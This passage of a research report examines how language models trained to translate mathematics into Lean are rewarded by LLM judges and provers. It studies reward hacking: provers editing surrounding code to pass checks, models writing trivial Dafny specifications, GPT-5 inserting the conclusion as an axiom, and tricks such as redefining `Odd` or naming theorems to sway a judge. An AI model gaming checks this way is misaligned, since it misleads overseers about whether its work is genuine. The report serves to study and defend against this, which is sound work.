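| FLMF | 160 deliberate corruptions, 129 natural errors | Yes: 20 with impossible hypotheses, 12 with missing content |
| ProofNet | Human formalisers | No, but 55 natural errors are weaker than the source |
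| *Beyond Compilation* | Models | No, though some natural errors are tautologies or conclusions of `True` |
| CriticLean's benchmark | Models | No |
| MathForm's judge test | Models | No |
| ReForm's judge test | Mostly human formalisers | No |
| *Reasoning without Gold Standards* | Models | No |

On FLMF, GPT-5.5 caught all 20 statements with impossible hypotheses and all 12 with missing content. These results are encouraging, but the errors were deliberate. The 55 weaker statements in ProofNet come closest to a test on natural errors, but Mei and Douglas don't report how many of them each judge accepted. None of the test sets consists of statements from a policy trained against the judge being tested.

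### The judges that supplied rewards

Pu and colleagues tested MathForm's reward judge, gpt-oss-20b, on 200 statements that their pipeline had accepted or rejected and human experts had relabelled. The judge's precision was 0.81, so 19% of the statements it accepted were wrong. Combined with its recall of 0.91 and accuracy of 85%, this implies that about half of the 200 statements were wrong and that the judge accepted 21% of those. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which graded MathForm's final results, accepted about 13% of the wrong statements.

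The harm done by a 21% false-positive rate depends on how many of the compiled statements are wrong. Suppose that 70% are wrong early in training, which is plausible on problems as hard as MathForm's. About 35% of the rewards would then go to wrong statements. After training, experts found 12 of 54 compiled statements wrong on FATE-H. At that error rate, only about 6% of the same judge's rewards would go to wrong statements. The share of rewards going to wrong statements can therefore fall as the policy improves, as long as the judge's false-positive rate stays the same.

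Training the judge can also reduce errors. Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 4,000 examples, rewarding the judge for agreeing with expert labels. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the false-positive rate from 24.8% to 14.4% but also lowered recall from 96.0% to 88.4%. The test set includes 50 statements that don't compile, which are probably easy to reject, so the false-positive rate on real mistranslations could be as high as 18%.

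Peng and colleagues built a large dataset with LLM critics. When people checked samples from it, between 0% and 31% of the accepted statements were wrong, depending on where the problems came from. Peng and colleagues describe their human standard as particularly strict.

ReForm used a 14-billion-parameter critic from the same project as its reward judge for final statements. On 859 expert-annotated statements, Chen and colleagues measured the critic's precision at 80.7%, its recall at 87.3% and its accuracy at 79.1%. These figures imply that it accepted about a third of the wrong statements. Of the seven judges they tested, GPT-5 had the highest precision, 88.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%.

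### Eight tries at a fixed judge

Pipelines often sample several statements for a problem and keep one that passes. Suppose that all k attempts are wrong and that the judge rejects each one independently with probability s, its specificity. The chance that it rejects them all is sᵏ. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge in FormaRL's tests, Huang and colleagues give the result for eight tries:

0.9222⁸ = 52.31% on miniF2F, and 0.7968⁸ = 16.25% on ProofNet.

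If the policy cannot formalise a ProofNet problem, this judge would thus accept at least one wrong statement in eight attempts 84% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 does better, but its specificity on ProofNet also drops, from 93.5% for one attempt to 59% over eight.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Peng and colleagues let a formaliser make up to 200 attempts at each of 500 problems, stopping once a statement compiled and the critic accepted it. The share of problems with an accepted statement was 12.6% after one attempt, 34.0% after ten and 52.8% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of passing, 87% of the problems would have had an accepted statement after 200 attempts. On the remaining problems, the formaliser probably repeated the same few mistakes and the critic kept rejecting them. But if the critic misses a mistake once, it will usually miss it again.

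### Why training is harsher than resampling

Training changes what the policy writes, whereas resampling only gives it more chances to get a wrong statement accepted. A judge's false-positive rate is an average over the wrong statements the policy was writing when someone measured it, so the rate can change during training.

A judge's false-positive rate can rise during training even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of one kind of wrong statement and 2% of all others, and that this kind makes up 5% of the policy's errors. The judge's overall false-positive rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9%, close to DeepSeek-V3's on altered ProofNet statements. Over eight tries on a problem that the policy can't formalise, it accepts at least one wrong statement 38% of the time. If training rewards errors of the first kind until they make up nearly all of the policy's errors, the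 false-positive rate rises to nearly 80% on a single try.

In Wang's experiments on school arithmetic, the smaller judge accepted more and more of the answers as training went on. Its final acceptance rate and the smaller policy's accuracy imply that it was accepting at least 88% of that policy's wrong answers by the end of training.

No published judge test could rule this out, because a test on statements from before training measures the 5.9% and not the 80%. A low average rate is therefore consistent with both the optimistic and the pessimistic view of C · S.

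### Using two judges

If judges' errors were independent, requiring two judges to accept each statement would prevent most wrong acceptances. Two judges that each accept 10% of wrong statements would both accept only 1% of them.

*Beyond Compilation* tests a two-judge rule of this kind, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An expert confirmed 67 of the 70 statements the rule accepted from the paper's own agent. For Aristotle, a formal reasoning system from the company Harmonic, a majority of three reviewers confirmed 44 of 46. The error rate among accepted statements was about 4% in both audits. The rule agreed with the reviewers on 54 of the 59 cases in the Aristotle sample, while LeanScorer, running on an older DeepSeek model, agreed on 45.

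The second judge contributed little to this precision. Across all the systems in the paper, Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 statements that GPT-5.2 accepted. The strict threshold of 9 out of 10 and the quality of the translations probably matter more. Only 6 of Aristotle's 53 compiled statements were wrong, and the rule accepted 2 of them. Extrapolating from the audit suggests that the rule accepted about 6 of 60 wrong statements from the agent.

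In one example from the paper, a judge missed an error that depends on Lean's conventions. The source says that a nonempty set of real matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the Lean hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so one of them missed the problem too.

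### Splitting the judge into separate checks

*Reasoning without Gold Standards* proposes replacing the single question "do these mean the same?" with narrower checks. The grounding check tests whether every symbol stands for something in the source or the library. The statement check compares each formal statement with its source sentence, and the coverage check tests whether every claim in the source appears in the formal version. An inference check tests whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises and steps. A formalisation must pass every check to be accepted. The coverage check looks especially useful against weakened statements, since a dropped conclusion leaves a source claim with no formal counterpart.

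The paper also works out what an extra check can achieve. Suppose a pipeline tries candidates in a fixed order and returns the first that passes its checks. It returns a wrong statement on a share w of problems and a correct one on a share c. The new check accepts a share m of those wrong statements and rejects a share g of the correct ones. With the new check added, the share of problems with a wrong result lies between

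m · w and w + c · g.

The upper limit is above w because rejecting a correct statement makes the pipeline try later candidates, which may be wrong. For example, suppose w = 10%, c = 70%, and a new check accepts 92% of the wrong statements and rejects 1% of the correct ones. The final share of wrong results is then between 9.2% and 10.7%, so the check may not help. An extra check helps only if it catches errors that the existing checks miss.

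In the paper's measurements, the statement check accepted 73% of wrong statements on ProofNet and 10% on miniF2F. The coverage check missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement check had missed. All the checks use the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, which may explain why asking it a different question rarely revealed a new error.

These rates come from small samples of 25 annotator-labelled drafts per dataset. Only one of the ProofNet drafts had a coverage error, so that sample gives little evidence of how well the coverage check works. In a separate experiment, removing the statement check raised the share of ProofNet problems with a wrong but passing result from 9.0% to 15.2%, while removing the coverage check raised it only to 9.7%. Another model supplied nearly all the verdicts for those figures, and it missed 72% of the wrong ProofNet drafts in the annotated sample, so the true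 shares are probably higher.

The paper uses the checks to revise statements and does not train a policy on them. It suggests that separate verdicts could give reinforcement learning a richer signal than a single score. They could at least show which kind of error was becoming more common. But if a policy found a kind of error that all the checks miss, they would all reward it.

### When the translator is better than the judge

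Judges also reject faithful statements, and this matters more as policies improve. *Beyond Compilation* had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's statements and rejected 54 that compiled. Opus 5.5, which could check details in Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors. GPT-5.2 also scored one translation 10 and an essentially identical one 2, and nine pairs of statements it graded differently were provably equivalent in Lean.

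The share of a judge's rejections that are correct depends on how many of the statements are unfaithful. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful.

Newer LLM judges also accept wrong statements. GPT-6.1 Sol, working alone, reviewed 69 human-labelled statements that the older GPT-5.2 had rejected. It caught 46 of the 57 that most human reviewers considered unfaithful, so it missed about one in five errors that GPT-5.2 had caught. Some of the 11 it missed may not be errors, since pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the 69 statements. Most reviewers considered 12 of the 69 faithful, but Lean confirmed errors in at least two of those.

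A policy as accurate as these newer models would lose most of its rewards because the judge rejects faithful statements written in an unfamiliar form. Training would then push the policy towards the encodings the judge prefers, whether or not they are more accurate.

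## Whether rewarding proofs pushes models to weaken statements

The reward C · S does not depend on whether anyone can prove the statement. Many developers want statements that a theorem-proving model can prove, so they also use the prover's results to train the policy. This filters out false statements, but it may also encourage weakened ones, which are usually easier to prove than faithful ones.

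### What a proof reward changes

Suppose the policy mistranslates "if n is odd, 8 divides n² − 1" by replacing 8 with either 4, which weakens the theorem, or 16, which makes it false. If the judge accepts 30% of each, both errors earn 0.30 on average under C · S, so training treats them alike.

Now add a third factor, P(y), which is 1 if a prover finds a proof of y that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise:

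r(x, y) = C(y) · S(x, y) · P(y).

The version with 16 gets no reward, while the version with 4 still gets nearly 0.30. The new factor also changes how both compare with a faithful statement. The 77% in the table is the rate at which FormaRL's judge accepted correct statements, and the other percentages are invented. All the statements compile.

| Statement | Judge accepts | Prover succeeds | Average reward, C · S | Average reward, C · S · P |
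|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, easy theorem | 77% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Faithful, hard theorem | 77% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Weakened | 30% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| False | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0 |

The faithful statement still gets the highest reward on the easy theorem, but on the hard theorem the weakened statement gets more than three times the reward of the faithful one.

In general, let R be the share of faithful statements that the judge accepts and f the share of weakened ones. Let π_F and π_W be the prover's success rates on each. The weakened statement earns more when

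f · π_W > R · π_F.

With the numbers in the table, a weakened statement earns more than a faithful one whenever the prover succeeds on less than 35% of faithful statements. A stricter judge that accepts only 6% of weakened statements lowers this threshold to 7%. But if the prover can never prove the faithful version, the weakened one earns more however rarely the judge accepts it. A proof reward is therefore most dangerous on problems too hard for the prover.

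### Prover feedback in Mathesis

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that formalises a problem and then tries to prove the resulting statement. The paper includes two faulty formalisations of the same problem. The problem gives a formula relating the terms of a sequence to their running total, and asks for a proof that consecutive terms always differ by the same amount. One formalisation lists this conclusion among its hypotheses, so the proof is immediate. The other adds up the wrong range of terms, and no proof exists. Rewarding proofs would encourage the first error and discourage the second.

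The policy started as Kimina-Autoformalizer, a 7-billion-parameter model, and its training had two stages. The first used GRPO on about 32,000 problems, with one point for compiling and one for the judge's approval. (Yu and colleagues added the two checks instead of multiplying them, so a statement that compiled with the wrong meaning still earned a point.)

In the second stage, the policy wrote several statements for each problem, Lean and a judge removed those that failed their checks, and the prover tried to prove the rest. Yu and colleagues labelled statements as preferred if the prover succeeded and as rejected if it failed. They then trained the policy on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

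Both the preferred and the rejected statements had already passed the judge, so the labels are the same whether the preferred statement is faithful or is a weakened one that the judge missed. The policy learns to phrase theorems in a way that suits the prover if both statements are faithful, but it learns to weaken them if the preferred one is weakened.

The benefit is real when the statements from before and after the second stage are both faithful. In one of the paper's examples, a factory's hourly profit depends on its production rate, and the problem asks for the profit from making *a* kilograms. The policy first wrote this as an integral, and the prover failed in all 32 attempts. After the second stage, the policy used plain algebra, and the prover succeeded 28 times. In another example, the policy replaced a measure-theoretic definition of a triangle's area with an ordinary formula,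 and the prover went from 0 successes in 32 attempts to 14. Yu and colleagues consider all these versions equivalent to the source problems.

They tested the trained policy on Gaokao-Formal, their collection of 495 proof problems from China's college entrance exam. The second stage raised the share of problems with an accepted statement within six attempts from 67% to 71%. It also raised proving success by an average of 13% across three provers.

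#### The test for weakening

Yu and colleagues also checked whether these gains came from weakened statements. Lean experts graded statements for 100 problems that had passed LeanScorer, the paper's automatic judge. The experts didn't know which version of the policy had written each statement, and they were told to fail any weakened one.

| Test set | Faithful before DPO | Faithful after DPO | Average proof length before | Average proof length after |
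|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao-Formal | 35 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 31.3 steps | 33.4 steps |
| miniF2F | 45 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 25.0 steps | 25.4 steps |

The experts judged slightly more statements faithful after DPO, which is direct evidence against large-scale weakening. But with 50 problems per set, the margin of error on the Gaokao-Formal change is about 17 points, so the experts could have missed a modest increase in weakened statements.

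The proof lengths are weaker evidence. They do rule out a policy that mostly wrote trivial statements, because its proofs would have been much shorter. But the averages exclude problems that the prover couldn't solve. If DPO enabled the prover to solve some harder problems, their long proofs could have raised the average even if other statements had become easier.

Experts found that only 70% to 78% of the statements LeanScorer accepted on Gaokao-Formal were correct, compared with 94% in the paper's own earlier test. The earlier test used statements from a different formaliser, so this may be another case where a judge does worse on a new policy's mistakes. Because more than 20% of the accepted statements were wrong, DPO could have reinforced many unfaithful statements, so it is more encouraging that it did no visible harm.

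The DPO stage was also short. It made one pass over a fixed set of statements, so the policy wrote no new ones as it learned. In online training, a policy that had begun to weaken statements would produce more weakened statements for the next update.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how poor a formalisation can be even when it is provable. Given that the equation x = a·eˣ has two solutions, the source problem is to prove that their ratio increases as *a* decreases. The formal version puts a claim about the ratio among the hypotheses, with the direction reversed, and its conclusion is `True`. Yu and colleagues discard statements with this conclusion. Even with the proper conclusion restored, this one would still have been vacuous, because its hypotheses require solutions for every value of *a*, and there are none when *a* is 1.

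### An experiment with logic puzzles

Kim and colleagues asked whether models exploit unfaithful translation when the goal is a proof but they haven't been trained with a reward for producing one. They count an error as formalisation gaming only if it lets a proof compile that would fail with a faithful translation. Leaving a condition out of a premise often counts, because more follows from the premise without it.

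In each of their 303 puzzles, the model gets premises in English and must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The puzzles come from two sets of logic problems, FOLIO (203) and Multi-LogiEval (100). The model writes the premises as Lean axioms and then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. The puzzles use everyday predicates that have no standard definition in Lean, so the model has to invent its own, which gives it more freedom than a formaliser has with ordinary mathematics.

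GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted every puzzle three times in each condition, with up to three tries per attempt to fix compilation errors. In the single-pass conditions, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together:

- **Baseline:** the model chose the answer itself.
- **Directed:** the prompt specified the answer to prove, and the model could report failure instead. Each puzzle ran twice, once for "true" and once for "false".
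- **Nudged:** the prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the example of a model reporting failure.

#### Single-pass results

Between 87% and 99% of single-pass outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the answer they were given.

The models reported failure about as often as a perfect model would. On FOLIO, "true" is the wrong answer to 64.5% of the puzzles and "false" is the wrong answer to 69.5%. In the directed condition, GPT-5 reported failure on 65.7% of its compiled attempts to prove "true" and 72.2% of those to prove "false". Under the nudge, these rates fell to 61.7% and 67.9%, slightly below a perfect model's rates. DeepSeek-R1's rates were similar.

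A small number of outputs proved a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 124 of these errors by whether the formalisation was faithful.

| Condition | Errors classified | Unfaithful formalisations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35 | 4 (11%) |
| Directed | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Nudged | 49 | 17 (35%) |

The nudge seems to have had some effect, although the numbers are small relative to the roughly 9,000 outputs. The classifier labelled the other 95 formalisations faithful. A valid proof from faithful premises can't establish a wrong answer, so the wrong answers in these cases must come from something else, such as a faulty puzzle, an answer reported the wrong way round, or a translation error that the classifier missed. Kim and colleagues found contradictory premises in seven FOLIO puzzles. When they checked 50 of the classifier's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms.

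The researchers also tested faithfulness by running each puzzle in both directions, since a faithful formalisation can't prove both "true" and "false" unless the premises contradict each other. After they removed faulty puzzles, each model proved both answers on at most four FOLIO puzzles per condition. On Multi-LogiEval the number was between 3 and 11, partly because some questions are ambiguous.

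Neither test is good at finding unfaithful translations that lead to the right answer. A model that invents an axiom to prove a true conclusion makes no visible mistake and would receive the full reward for its proof.

#### Two-stage results

In a fourth condition, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A second call to the same model received this code and had to supply the proof without changing anything else. The aim was to stop the model from adjusting the translation to suit the proof.

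GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts, or about 12%. Kim and colleagues excluded two cases with faulty puzzles and classified the other 105. Of these, 59 assumed the conclusion, 17 added common knowledge that the premises didn't state, 13 added invented facts, and 12 introduced a contradiction.

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proofs. Of the 88 puzzles affected, 73 had at least one run in which it added none. On those 73, runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

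The design of the second stage probably contributed. The first call had to write the theorem before anyone had worked out whether it followed from the premises, so the second call often received a theorem that could not be proved. The second call's prompt allowed "uncertain" as the final answer, but it also asked for complete code and showed only a successful example. A model could not honestly complete the proof of an unprovable theorem. On FOLIO, 90 of the 111 wrong answers for which GPT-5 produced a proof in this condition were on puzzles whose correct answer is "uncertain".

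DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two attempts. Its errors were in the first stage, where it sometimes mistranslated a premise in a way that made the proof easy. A program can detect GPT-5's additions by comparing the code from the two stages, but DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations appear in both stages, so detecting them requires comparing the code with the English. The LLM judge missed some of these mistranslations.

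#### Case 177

One FOLIO puzzle shows the difference between the models. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion says that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. To get from one to the other, a proof needs a rule connecting medals won at a place with medals won at the event held there, and the puzzle doesn't state one. With simplified names, the two translations look like this:

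```
-- GPT-5
axiom p3 : MostMedalsAtPlace US Tokyo
theorem goal : MostMedalsAtGames US LastOlympics := by sorry

-- DeepSeek-R1
axiom p3 : MostMedals US LastOlympics
theorem goal : MostMedals US LastOlympics := by sorry
```

GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, as the English does, and then couldn't prove the theorem. In the second stage, it added the conclusion as an axiom, though adding the missing rule would have been more reasonable. The code compiled, but GPT-5's final answer was "uncertain", and it called the axiom illegitimate.

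DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. It gave the correct label, "true", and the judge didn't flag the problem.

It is debatable how unfaithful DeepSeek-R1's translation is, because in a passage about the Olympics, "won the most medals in Tokyo" plainly refers to the Games, and a human formaliser might write the same thing. GPT-5's axiom is much harder to defend, but GPT-5 disclosed it. A reward based only on whether the proof compiled would have been the same for both models, regardless of GPT-5's disclosure.

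#### What prompting leaves open

Kim and colleagues prompted finished models and did not train them, so their results show only the starting rate of these errors in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which is one of the two factors in exposure. Training on proofs could make a rare error common or leave it rare, but the experiment did not test this.

The low rate in single-pass generation also depends on the model having an acceptable way to report failure. Under C · S · P, a report of failure earns 0, the same as a proof that doesn't compile. A policy that initially reported failure as honestly as GPT-5 did in the directed condition would therefore get no reward for doing so.

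### Training on verification alone

The closest training evidence comes from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny program includes a specification, which states what the program may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets this specification. Writing a specification for existing code is similar to formalising a theorem, because a weaker specification is also easier to verify.

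*SpecRL* gives the example of a program that returns the largest number in a list. A good specification requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and to be in the list itself. Without the second requirement, the program still verifies, but the specification would also allow a result of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), not to be confused with ReForm, the formaliser that criticises its own work, trained models to write such specifications. The main comparison used a 3-billion-parameter model that first learned Dafny from 3,000 examples and was then trained with GRPO on another 4,500. One version of the reward depended only on whether the output compiled and verified.

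With this reward, the share of outputs that verified rose substantially, but the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference fell throughout training. The model had learned to leave out guarantees that were hard to verify and to write trivial specifications. When Yan and colleagues added a reward for matching or exceeding the strength of the reference, the decline stopped, though the verification rate was slightly lower.

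This is good evidence that a reward for proofs alone causes weakening. The model chose its own specifications, their quality fell as the model's reward rose, and changing the reward stopped the fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications for the training data, so some were probably weak, but that doesn't explain why the model's specifications got worse relative to them.

However, the experiment had no semantic judge. Its reward was C · P in this report's notation, while a formaliser with prover feedback trains on something closer to C · S · P. A judge would probably reject the most trivial specifications, but it might accept one that omits one of three guarantees, which is the same problem as a dropped condition in a theorem.

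A similar problem arises when one model invents Lean theorems for another to prove. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a method to guard against the invented theorems degenerating. The same language model, in a third role, scores each theorem by how natural it is and how relevant it is to the target problems.

### Weak specifications already in the data

A policy can also benefit from weak statements that it didn't write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs for fixed specifications. The 618 training tasks came from a collection of programming exercises. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. Any program that changed its specification or switched off the verifier received 0.

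The average reward on 265 separate test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then looked at the outputs for the five test tasks the software had logged, and found that some high scores meant little. One exercise asked for a calculation about packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result not be negative. The model wrote a program that always returned 0, and the program passed verification. In another task, the prompt already contained a function that computed the answer, and the model just called it.

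The model had found the easiest program that satisfied the specification as written. It hadn't weakened the specification, because the reward blocked changes to it. With only five tasks logged, we can't tell how much of the 0.581 came from tasks like these.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, difficulty and whether they gave away the answer. Only 1,149 passed, including 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the average test reward reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The lower reward than in the earlier run doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward was undeserved, since the new tasks were also harder and came from more sources. The filtered tasks were still learnable, as training raised the verified share from 9.7% to 31.1% when Tan let the model revise its programs after reading the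 verifier's errors.

Autoformalisation can create the same problem for theorem provers. If a formaliser's accepted statements include weakened ones, a prover trained on them will earn many of its early rewards by proving the weakened statements, and its reported success rate will overstate its ability. Group-relative scoring limits the damage somewhat, because a trivial theorem stops influencing training once every attempt at it succeeds.

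### A sudden rise at step 80

While training *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, a 560-billion-parameter system, a team at the company Meituan saw reward hacking on theorems whose wording was fixed. The share of proof attempts that passed jumped around step 80 of reinforcement learning, and the team found the rise suspicious and investigated.

The reward checked that the code compiled and that the target theorem still had its original definition. The model could edit everything around the theorem, because genuine proofs often need extra imports, helper definitions and lemmas. It learned to use this freedom to get code accepted without a genuine proof. The redefinition of `Odd` in the first section works similarly.

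The team wrote a stricter check that parses the whole file and compares its structure with the original to find components that would allow cheating. They then resumed training from the step 80 model with the new check in the reward. To measure the effect, they had both versions of the model attempt the same number of training problems and applied the checks one after another.

| Check | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
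|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 of 1,024 (97.9%) | 715 of 1,024 (69.8%) |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Also passes the stricter check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the original reward, 713 of the 999 apparent successes failed the stricter check. The model trained with the repaired reward had a much lower apparent success rate but produced 74% more valid proofs. Cheating had therefore inflated the score and also taken the place of real proofs that the model could have found.

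The repair was incomplete at that point. Of the 702 proofs from the repaired run that passed the older checks, 203 still failed the new one. Training had resumed from a model that had already begun to cheat, and 16 more steps may not have been enough to remove this behaviour.

This is the clearest case of reward hacking in Lean among these studies, but it occurred at the proof stage. A program could detect the cheating reliably because the original theorem was available for comparison. A formaliser's output can only be compared with an English source, and checking the file's structure can't establish whether a hypothesis belongs there.

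### Incentive, capability and intent

The strongest evidence about incentives comes from studies in which researchers changed the reward and the models' behaviour changed too. Yan and colleagues did this for models that write specifications, and the Meituan team did it for a prover. Tan's filtering changed too many things at once to show the same effect. The result from Yu and colleagues suggests the opposite, but their policy had a judge before the prover and only one short round of training on the prover's results.

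Limited ability explains part of the behaviour. GPT-5 added axioms mostly after its first proof attempts had failed, and the model in *Re:Form* dropped the guarantees it couldn't verify. A stronger prover should reduce the pressure to weaken statements by raising π_F, the success rate on faithful statements. It can't help when no proof exists, as with the FOLIO puzzles whose answer is "uncertain" or a source that contains a mistake.

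None of these experiments establishes intent. DeepSeek-R1's remark about triviality comes closest, since the model noted the consequence in its reasoning before it chose the translation, but it may have chosen that reading because it seemed the natural one. GPT-5's admission in the same puzzle fits poorly with an attempt to deceive. Training can produce weakened statements without any intent, because the update depends only on which outputs earned a reward. The Meituan team could repair their reward without deciding whether the model had meant to cheat.

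A direct test would be to train two copies of the same formaliser online on problems of varied difficulty, rewarding one with C · S and the other with C · S · P. Experts who didn't know which copy wrote each statement would then count the weakened ones. If the formula above is right, the second copy should weaken more statements than the first, mainly on problems where the prover rarely proves the faithful version.

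## Rules that forbid trivial and weakened statements

Many developers try to prevent unfaithful statements with explicit rules. They tell the judge what to reject, discard some outputs before they reach the judge, give certain forms zero reward, or forbid certain outputs in the instructions of the model that writes the statement. Most of these rules block only some of the unfaithful versions of the odd-number theorem, and almost nobody has measured the effect of any single rule.

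### Instructions to the judge

In FormaRL, Huang and colleagues use a short prompt to ask the judge whether the English problem and the Lean translation are equivalent, and require "exactly the same conditions and conclusions". The judge must also answer "false" if the formal statement is empty or has a strange format. If the software can't find a verdict in the judge's reply, it counts the reply as "false".

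The phrase about conditions and conclusions matters more than the word "equivalent". Any two theorems are logically equivalent, so a judge that took the word literally could accept "4 divides n² − 1" as a translation of "8 divides n² − 1". Comparing the conclusions shows that the 8 has become a 4.

Pu and colleagues give MathForm's judge a longer list of checks. It has to check that the Lean code includes every constraint in the English, adds no others, and makes no condition stronger or weaker. It also has to identify what kind of object the source is implicitly about. This helps with the odd-number theorem, because "if n is odd" leaves implicit that n is an integer, and a very literal judge could count `(n : ℤ)` as an extra condition.

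The list also covers the order of "for all" and "there exists". In the odd-number theorem, for every odd n there is a k with n² − 1 = 8k. Swapping the order would make the theorem false, because no single k works for every odd n: n = 1 gives k = 0 and n = 3 gives k = 1. Swapping in the other direction can weaken a theorem, as happened with the constant in Flyspeck.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) studies models that translate a theorem together with its proof, and uses a separate judge prompt for each part. Under the proof prompt, the judge must reject a proof that is empty, `sorry`, `admit` (a similar placeholder) or otherwise degenerate. The statement prompt has no such clause. Under it, the judge decides whether the Lean theorem expresses the same proposition as the English, so a conclusion of `True` should fail because it differs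 from the source. However, this judge receives only the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. If a file redefined `Odd`, the judge would receive the same text as for the faithful version, so no instruction could help it detect the change.

The ban on placeholders was not fully effective. In one part of the study, 1,902 translations from four systems passed the compiler and both judgements, but 12 of them contained `sorry` or `admit` outside comments. The instruction may not have covered these cases, since it describes proofs that consist only of a placeholder, not proofs that use one for a single step. A simple text search would find all 12.

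Neither Huang and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues compare their prompt with a different one. Their judges' false-positive rates don't show which prompt is better, because the two groups used different judges and test statements. The closest evidence comes from Simonds and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where only the most explicit instructions kept a policy from exploiting the judge. This suggests that wording can matter a great deal, at least for a task that is much easier to judge than autoformalisation.

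### Removing comments and extra code

FormaRL strips comments before judging, so its judge would never see the first line of this file:

```
-- If n is odd, then 8 divides n ^ 2 - 1.
theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : True := by
  sorry
```

Gui and colleagues use a different safeguard in a test of whether models preserve a gap in a proof. They tell the judge to ignore comments and to quote the code that supports its verdict. A program then deletes the comments and discards the verdict if the quotation isn't in the remaining code. This also catches invented quotations, but deleting the comments before the judge reads the code is the safer way to stop them from influencing its verdict.

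Both procedures leave the theorem's name in place. A name such as `eight_divides_n_squared_minus_one_if_n_is_odd` gives the judge as much information as the comment did, whatever the theorem concludes. Replacing it with a neutral name would remove this information without changing the mathematics.

No experiment compares a judge's verdicts with and without comments. There is some reason to expect a difference, because when FormaRL's training didn't require answers to compile, its judge accepted most of those that simply copied the English problem.

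Other rules limit what the file can contain. While building MathForm's dataset, Pu and colleagues discarded any output with proof steps or other content beyond the formal statement. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) gives its formaliser a fixed header and tells it to write exactly one lemma or theorem, with one `:= by` and one `sorry`.

A strict version of this rule blocks the redefined `Odd`, since the definition is extra content. A program that only checked that the file had one `theorem`, one `:= by` and one `sorry` would miss it, because the line `def Odd (n : ℤ) : Prop := n = 1` contains none of them. The program has to reject every declaration other than the theorem.

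The other five unfaithful versions each consist of a single theorem, so they pass. The rule also causes problems in advanced mathematics, where an honest formaliser often has to define something that Mathlib lacks. Banning new definitions would then make a faithful statement impossible, so somebody has to check them instead.

### Fixing the statement before the proof

A model that writes both the statement and the proof can weaken the statement when the proof fails. Fixing the statement first removes this option. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) fixes the target statements for 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited each statement, and the AI agent supplies only the proof and supporting material.

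Jana and colleagues separate writing the statement from proving it within an automatic system. They tell the agent that writes the statement to leave `sorry` in place of the proof and not to look for one. An agent that isn't trying to prove a statement has less reason to weaken it, for example by replacing "8 divides n² − 1" with "4 divides n² − 1".

Freezing a statement protects it only from later changes, so if the first draft already contains the 4, the mistake stays. The rule also needs a program to enforce it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 added axioms to a formalisation that it was supposed to leave alone. The program must compare the definitions as well as the theorem, because otherwise the prover could keep `Odd n` in the theorem and change the definition of `Odd`.

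### Zero reward for empty specifications

*SpecRL* puts its prohibitions directly into the reward. The model receives a Dafny program and has to write a specification for it, along with the hints that the verifier needs. The reward has four parts:

- 0.05 if the software can extract Dafny code from the answer;
- 0.15 if the code compiles;
- 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets its specification;
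- up to 0.50 for how many wrong results the specification rules out.

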